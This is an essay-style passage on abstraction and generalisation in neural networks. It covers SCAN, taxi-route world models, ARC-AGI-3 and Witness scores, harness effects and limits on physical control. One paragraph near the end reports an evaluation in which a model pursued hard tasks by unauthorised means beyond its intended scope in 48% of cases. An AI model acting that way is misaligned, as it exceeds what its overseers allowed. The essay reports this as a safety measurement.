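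The proof assumes that the agent observes everything and that the environment's rules never change, so it does not cover markets. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, though random behaviour makes the estimates less accurate. Richens and colleagues also show that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. In a familiar environment, an agent can plan perfectly from a table of what follows each action without knowing which of two simultaneous changes caused the other.

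### New combinations of known parts

A learner that understands the parts of a situation should cope when they appear together for the first time. *Generalization without systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested this with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump around left twice", each with one correct sequence of actions. In one test, the training data included "jump" only by itself, but every use of "walk", "run" and "look". The networks then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice". In another test, they had to produce longer action sequences than any in training.

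Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks lacked rules such as "to do x twice, do x and then do x", where x can be any command. With such a rule, a network that learns what "jump" means can also carry out "jump twice". Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, later trained a standard network on a stream of small tasks in which the meanings of the words kept changing. The network had to infer each word's current meaning from a few examples and use it in new commands.

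| SCAN test | Best network, 2017 | Network trained on changing meanings, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection of unseen commands | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| New uses of "jump" | 1.2% | 99.78% |
| Longer action sequences | 20.8% | 0% |

The 2023 network had no built-in rules, so practice at combining words was enough for it to handle new ones. Lake and Baroni found that the method works when a new task resembles the practice tasks, even if its commands are new. Practice therefore widened the range of familiar tasks but did not remove the limit, which explains why the network failed completely on longer sequences. People also make mistakes. In a separate test with invented words, 25 volunteers gave the rule-based answer 80.7% of the time, and a version of the network that imitated human errors did so 82.4% of the time.

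Researchers dispute how much such tests prove. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) suggests that many successes by models that answer directly may come from how benchmarks split their examples. It also finds that performance falls as test combinations become less like the training ones, even for models that work step by step.

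Writing out the steps does help, though, because each written step turns part of an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models learned some list operations, such as reversal, only as single steps. They combined these operations accurately in nine-step tasks when they wrote out intermediate results, but did poorly when they did not.

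For images, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports accuracy drops of 27–95% on unseen combinations of properties such as colour and shape. Training on more examples of the same combinations did not fix this, but training on a wider variety of combinations did. The networks that generalised well represented each property separately, so that the representation of a red cube was roughly the sum of one for "red" and one for "cube". In theory, such a network needs to see each value of a property in only two combinations. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 of the 100 combinations could be enough.

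This is much better than the driving calculation that required 16 million scenes to cover every set of four conditions, but adding up parts works only when the parts do not interact. Suppose a car at 20 metres per second needs 43 metres to stop on a dry road and 60 on a wet one, and its cameras see 55 metres at night and 200 by day. It can stop within the distance it sees on a wet day and on a dry night, but not on a wet night. A system that had learned only that rain and darkness were each safe would wrongly treat a wet night as safe. A system that compared stopping distance with visible distance would recognise the danger without any training on wet nights. Recombining parts safely therefore also depends on knowing how they affect each other.

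### Accurate directions that fail on detours

A system can perform very well on average without a usable abstraction. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. In their version of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, and play continues until the board is full. Because columns are rarely full, a program that picks them at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping track of the board.

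Their main experiment used taxi routes in Manhattan. They trained networks similar to language models to predict the next turn from a starting point, a destination and the turns so far. One network trained on shortest routes and another on random routes. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal, and the first network found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time. The researchers then sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with a random legal one, much as a road closure might force a detour, and counted how many routes remained valid.

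| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

A real map would give 100% in every row. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the second network's directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations. They also found that the second network was consistent only half the time when comparing two routes that had reached the same intersection with the same destination, and so had identical legal continuations. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

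In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) reach a different conclusion about the network trained on random routes. From its internal activity, they could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they altered that activity to represent a different intersection, the network usually chose a turn that suited the new place, so it was using its internal map. It went wrong mainly when it lost track of its position. This happened most in states where the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states made up 0.1% of training states and 5.4% of states in one test.

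Beckmann and colleagues then strengthened the network's signal for the correct position after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on their own detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Errors in the network's tracking of its position therefore account for most of the illegal turns but only part of the detour failures.

Their analysis is more persuasive for this network, because they tested the causes of the errors directly. For the network trained on shortest routes, their analysis supports Vafa and colleagues, since only 12.7% of intersections were identifiable to the same standard. Varied training produced a much better map, and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that networks with more layers also did much better. But even with a correct map, the network made errors when it failed to locate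 the taxi on it.

### Knowing where an abstraction stops applying

Every abstraction drops details on the assumption that they do not matter. The earlier rule of braking 44 metres from an obstacle, for example, fails on ice. A learner therefore needs to know both the rule and the conditions under which it holds.

*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) treats this as learning several causal models and the hidden conditions that switch between them. Its agent experiments on its surroundings to find both, and it generalised to new settings in tests that included a robot arm. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* deals with the uncertainty that remains when a decision is made. It gives a planner probabilities for both the current state of the world and which set of rules is in force, and shows that standard planning methods still work.

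Suppose a car starts with a 1% probability that the road is icy. When it brakes lightly, a wheel slips, which happens 90% of the time on ice and 2% of the time on a dry road. The probability of ice rises to 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0198), or about 31%. A dry road is still more likely, but stopping takes much longer on ice, so slowing down is sensible.

The weakness of this method is that its probabilities cover only the listed conditions. If the wheel slipped on spilled grain, the car would still divide the probability between ice and a dry road. Adding an "unknown" option helps only if the designers can say how likely a slip would be under it, and detectors of unfamiliar inputs face the same difficulty. Slowing down happens to suit grain as well as ice, so a cautious response can be right even when every listed explanation is wrong.

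### Built-in structure or scale

Researchers have long disagreed about whether networks can learn such abstractions from data or need some of the structure built in. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the networks of the time could not account for the systematic way people combine ideas. Marcus made a related argument using English verbs. People can form the past tense of an invented verb by adding "-ed", however little it resembles verbs they know, so he and Steven Pinker proposed that the brain combines a pattern-matching system for irregular verbs with explicit rules for regular ones.

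Chollet also favours combining neural networks with program search. He thinks neural networks are good at judging resemblance to known examples, which suits perception, but that tasks such as sorting a list need discrete programs. A computer can search for such a program by trying combinations of basic operations, but the number of combinations makes this difficult. With 142 operations, there are about 400 million sequences of four and 58 billion of five. Chollet would use a neural network to guide the search towards promising programs. Language models that write and test their own code already work somewhat like this.

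General methods that exploit more computing power have a good historical record. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) contrasts Goyal and Bengio, who argue that reliable generalisation needs assumptions that scale alone does not supply, with the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that such methods have consistently beaten designs with built-in human knowledge.

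Experiments show that networks can develop symbol-like mechanisms by themselves. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained networks from scratch on abstract sequence tasks like the "sun moon" example. Networks that saw few words and few rules first relied on simple statistics, then developed symbolic mechanisms with longer training. Varied data encouraged these mechanisms, which did not depend on assumptions built into the network's design. This weakens Marcus's claim that neural networks have no good way to acquire sufficiently general abstractions.

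*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) finds symbolic structure in a wide range of models but concludes that they implement symbol systems only approximately. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) maintains that networks still lack human-like compositional ability. It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning adds. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) cites evidence that larger models and more data can produce correct answers on unseen combinations if training covers enough combinations. It notes that such coverage is not always sufficient, and that most of this work did not examine how later training changes a language model's reasoning.

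Part of the disagreement is about explaining the human mind. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) says the original debate was never about whether a network could behave systematically. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that behaviour once taken as evidence for symbols in the mind no longer settles whether the mind uses them, because networks now produce it too. Explaining the mind matters less for safety, because an engineer cares whether the behaviour holds up on unfamiliar inputs, whatever mechanism produces it.

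Built-in structure has two advantages. Designers can guarantee that a system ignores a detail they know is irrelevant. *The Illusion of Replacement* reports that, among networks that predict the forces between atoms, those designed to take account of rotation kept their advantage as the networks grew. A similar guarantee would deal with a lorry at an unfamiliar angle better than any number of pictures. Explicit rules are also easier to verify. A programmer can prove that Chollet's addition program works for all inputs, whereas engineers can only test a network that has learned to add on a sample of inputs.

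But designers can build in only what they already know. Nobody has written down everything that makes an object in the road dangerous, and Marcus's rule would still depend on a learned perception system to detect that something big was there.

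## How well current models abstract in environments they have not seen

One practical way to test a system's abstractions, whether built in or learned, is to put it in an environment whose rules it does not know. The ARC-AGI tests (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) do this with puzzles and games. Chollet began the series in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs it.

In the first two versions of the ARC-AGI benchmark, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid of a pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winning contest entry solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles in 2020, and the best score in the 2024 contest was 53.5%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus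 5 scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the harder second version.

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that models have been trained, perhaps by accident, on very large numbers of puzzles similar to those in its ARC tests. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC files use this colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The foundation therefore deliberately made the hidden games in the third version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, unlike the public ones.

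### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of 135 small computer games. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the player can press a few keys or click on cells. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so a player needs only basic ideas such as objects, shapes and gravity.

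Ten members of the public try each game, and the foundation keeps it only if at least two of them finish every level. For each level, it ranks the people who finished by the number of actions they took and uses the middle person's count, h, as the baseline. If an AI agent finishes the level in a actions, it scores

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

According to *VISTA* (2026), a paper on software for playing these games, the official scorer divides the baseline number of actions for a level by the number the agent took, and squares the result. If the baseline is 10, an agent that takes 100 actions scores (10/100)² = 1%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. An unfinished level scores nothing, and the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the baseline. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. An agent that finished only the first three levels of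 a five-level game, each in twice the baseline number of actions, would score (1 + 2 + 3) × 25% / 15 = 10%.

The typical person scores well below 100%, because people who give up earn nothing for the remaining levels and squaring lowers the scores of slow players. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. The other 110 games are hidden and harder. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 of them and uses the other 55 for its annual contest.

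### Scores from March to December 2026

No model reached 1% in March. The best score was 0.50%. If each game had five levels, a model would get about that score by matching people on the first level of one game in 13 and failing every other level.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
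| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the December ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

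Astra's 99.9% score means it finished every level of every game. The last level of a six-level game carries 6/21 of that game's weight, so missing it in one of the 55 games would have cut the total by about half a point.

Smaller systems have also improved. Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 contest with a system that can run offline, scoring 72.56% on hidden games. The runner-up finished 1.40 points behind, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. These entries were built for the contest, so they are weaker evidence of general ability than the commercial models' scores, but they show that a system can cope with unfamiliar games without a remote data centre.

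### From false analogies to written rules

In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* identified causes for these low scores. Researchers used coding agents to compare 160 recorded attempts with a correct strategy for each game, then checked the findings by hand.

The most common failure was to notice the effect of an action without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 found by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another key dipped the container in paint. It never combined these actions into a plan to reproduce the target pattern by turning the container the right way and then dipping it.

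The models also mistook new games for older games such as Tetris, Pong, Sokoban and Frogger. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and spent its moves on actions that made sense only in Breakout. The reactor networks of the 1990s made the same kind of mistake when they assigned every new accident to a category on their list.

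Models sometimes kept a wrong theory because it worked at first. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but the model kept its false theory and never recovered. The false theory and the correct one both fitted the first level, so finishing it was no evidence that the model had the right one. Similarly, D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers performed equally well on ordinary photographs, so those results could not distinguish between them.

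GPT-6 Astra did much better at this step. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track the game state and plan moves. Opus 5 had already translated some games into algebra and written its own equations for reflections. A rule such as "this key rotates the container, that key dips it" works for any target pattern, whereas a list of the moves that solved level 1 works only for level 1, like the list of sums in Chollet's example.

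Other developers built this habit into software around a model. Retrodict, an agent on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, must show that a proposed rule reproduces every recorded frame of the game so far before it can use another move on that rule. Another agent on the leaderboard writes its theory as a Python program, tests the program and plans with it. These agents scored 99–100% on the public games, at a total cost of $400 to $2,986. Public scores alone prove little, since ARC Prize distributes a program that gets 100% on those games by replaying human moves. But checking a theory against all past observations directly addresses the teleporting mistake.

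### What the harness contributes

A model's score depends heavily on its harness. OpenAI found two weaknesses in the standard harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see at most about 42 past screens.

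OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and its output fell to about a sixth. The foundation later tested GPT-6 Astra on hidden games in a similar way, with an adapter that preserves reasoning between moves:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Adapter | Cost |
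|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the standard harness, more reasoning helped a great deal, probably because the model had to work out much of the game again at every move. It also saved money, because the model needed fewer moves. With the adapter, more reasoning barely changed the score. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same reasoning effort, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) and were about 3.66 times faster, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The article also notes that news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's like-for-like figure is 62.7%.

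Dependence on a harness weakens the results only if the harness supplies the abstraction. Letting a model remember its own reasoning does not supply it, and human players can remember theirs too. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all customers and "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3", provided that testers report the settings and costs. On that view, 62.7% is the fairer number for comparing Astra with other models, and 99.9% is the better estimate of what Astra can do in ordinary use.

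A harness that contains strategies can help a model on one game and not on another. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the whole public set. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, against 0.0% without it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% either way. TR87 was not one of the three games, so the harness did carry over to at least one new game, although the foundation concludes that engineered harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. The harness's developers had no way of knowing in advance which games it would suit.

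Changing how Astra's memory worked moved its score by 37 points without any change to the model. A certifier would therefore need to treat the harness as part of the system and test a new harness as thoroughly as a new model.

### Is the skill general or specific to these games?

Sutskever's remark that models generalise dramatically worse than people was hard to dispute when all models scored under 1% on the hidden games. Six months later, a model scored 62.7% on the same games with a similarly simple harness. Memorised solutions probably don't explain the score, because nobody outside the foundation should have seen those games, and they were designed to differ from the public ones.

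Practice at this type of game is a more plausible explanation for the gain. Opus 5 was developed after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, and The Decoder suggests that Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles, though the company has not explained the gain. From such practice, a model could learn to try every key once, watch what changes and look for a pattern. That strategy is useful in any game of this type but not necessarily elsewhere. Lake and Baroni's network likewise mastered new commands only when the tasks resembled those it had practised.

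A private test from another group helps distinguish between the explanations. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles in which the player draws a path across a grid and must discover which hidden rules make a path valid. After a wrong answer, the game highlights the cells that broke a rule. Each of the 17 private games has 20 levels, and a run ends at the first level that the model cannot solve within 300 actions. Models receive the board as text and can record their hypotheses, but cannot run code. Scoring follows ARC-AGI-3, and the human baseline comes from the test's own team members.

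| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Witness, first 5 levels | Witness, all 20 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 23.0 | 3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | About 20% | 36.4 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 27.6 | 11.3 |

Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but only a fifth higher on the first five Witness levels. Across all 20 Witness levels, Astra's score was more than three times Sol's, and the four models ranked in the same order as on ARC-AGI-3. Ning and colleagues designed the first levels to introduce the rules and the later ones to test planning with rules the player already knows. So on Witness, the newer models improved more at using rules than at finding them.

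In an experiment on eight public Witness games, Opus 5 scored 59.9 when it had to discover the rules and 97.8 when the researchers told it the rules. With the rules, it also solved the first five levels in all 40 runs. Finding the right abstraction was most of the difficulty, at least for that model.

Familiar rules had helped Opus 5 in earlier Witness tests. On one puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less usual way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation replied that one weak result could be an isolated regression. The September results partly support him, since Opus 5 solved 405 of 1,700 levels across all 17 private games, twice as many as Opus 4.8.

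Ning and colleagues also measured how well training on such puzzles transfers. They trained a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, by reinforcement learning on 22 games that shared no rules with the private ones. Its score on the first five levels of the private games rose from 2.1 to 5.4, though it still failed most of those games. It also gained an average of 4.1 percentage points on four tests of discovery from other groups.

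These scores also depend on the harness. Ning and colleagues report that several models did much worse when they received the raw grid instead of the text version, and a harness that preserved reasoning as the ARC adapter does might raise Astra's Witness score. The evidence so far suggests that frontier models have become much better at working out unfamiliar rules, and that the improvement extends beyond ARC-AGI-3 but is a good deal smaller than that test alone would suggest. According to TNW, ARC Prize is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). ARC Prize plans a fourth version of the test for early 2027 that will require new ideas as well as the discovery of rules.

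### From games to physical control

Playing an unfamiliar game well differs from controlling a machine in unfamiliar conditions mainly because players can experiment safely. They learn by pressing keys to see what happens, and many games let them undo a move or restart a level. An agent can get a perfect score while making as many mistakes as the baseline person did. A reactor operator who does not know whether a valve is open cannot safely try every switch, and a car that hits an overturned trailer cannot try again. The foundation's scoring does reward agents that learn from fewer actions, which would reduce this danger, but a single bad action can still cause an accident.

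The games also change only when the agent acts, so a model can take any amount of time to reason. If a model took ten seconds over a decision while driving, a car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover 200 metres, over four times the distance it needs to stop. In some other work, the same delay would hardly matter. At Three Mile Island the stuck valve leaked for over two hours, so an adviser that needed ten minutes to reach the right diagnosis would still have been in time. But it would have had to work from the instrument readings alone, without the experiments that the games permit.

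Cost is also an obstacle to using frontier models for direct control. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, for games that people can usually finish within 20 minutes. If a game takes 500 actions, that is 68 cents an action, and a controller making ten decisions a second at that price would cost nearly $25,000 an hour. A frontier model is therefore more plausible as an occasional adviser to a fast, simple controller, much as Waymo describes using a Gemini-based model alongside its driving software. Smaller systems that run offline, like the contest entries, might come closer to direct control, but they finish fewer games.

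The perfect scores also provide little evidence about rare failures. If a model finishes all 55 games, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that it would fail on fewer than about 5% of similar new games. By comparison, aviation's least strict safety level allows one failure in 1,000 hours. Testing more levels of the same games can't replace testing more games, because a model that has misunderstood a game's rules will tend to fail on all its remaining levels.

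OpenAI has tested for a different failure, in which a capable agent pursues its task by unauthorised means. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large improvement in behaviour that game scores don't measure. As with the games, how strongly the result supports a low true rate depends on the number and variety of cases.

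Robots give a more direct test of physical skill. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that controls robots, sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. At that rate, a robot handling one part a minute would fail 2.4 times an hour. Most of those failures would only put a part in the wrong place. If 1 in 10,000 failures injured someone, there would be 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ injuries an hour, 240 times the least strict automotive target.

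A production line is also a controlled setting, with known parts in known positions, so its 96% is closer to a measure of performance in familiar conditions than in new ones. Green and colleagues' tests on unseen drone tracks are closer to a test of new conditions, but they used small networks trained for racing, not frontier models.
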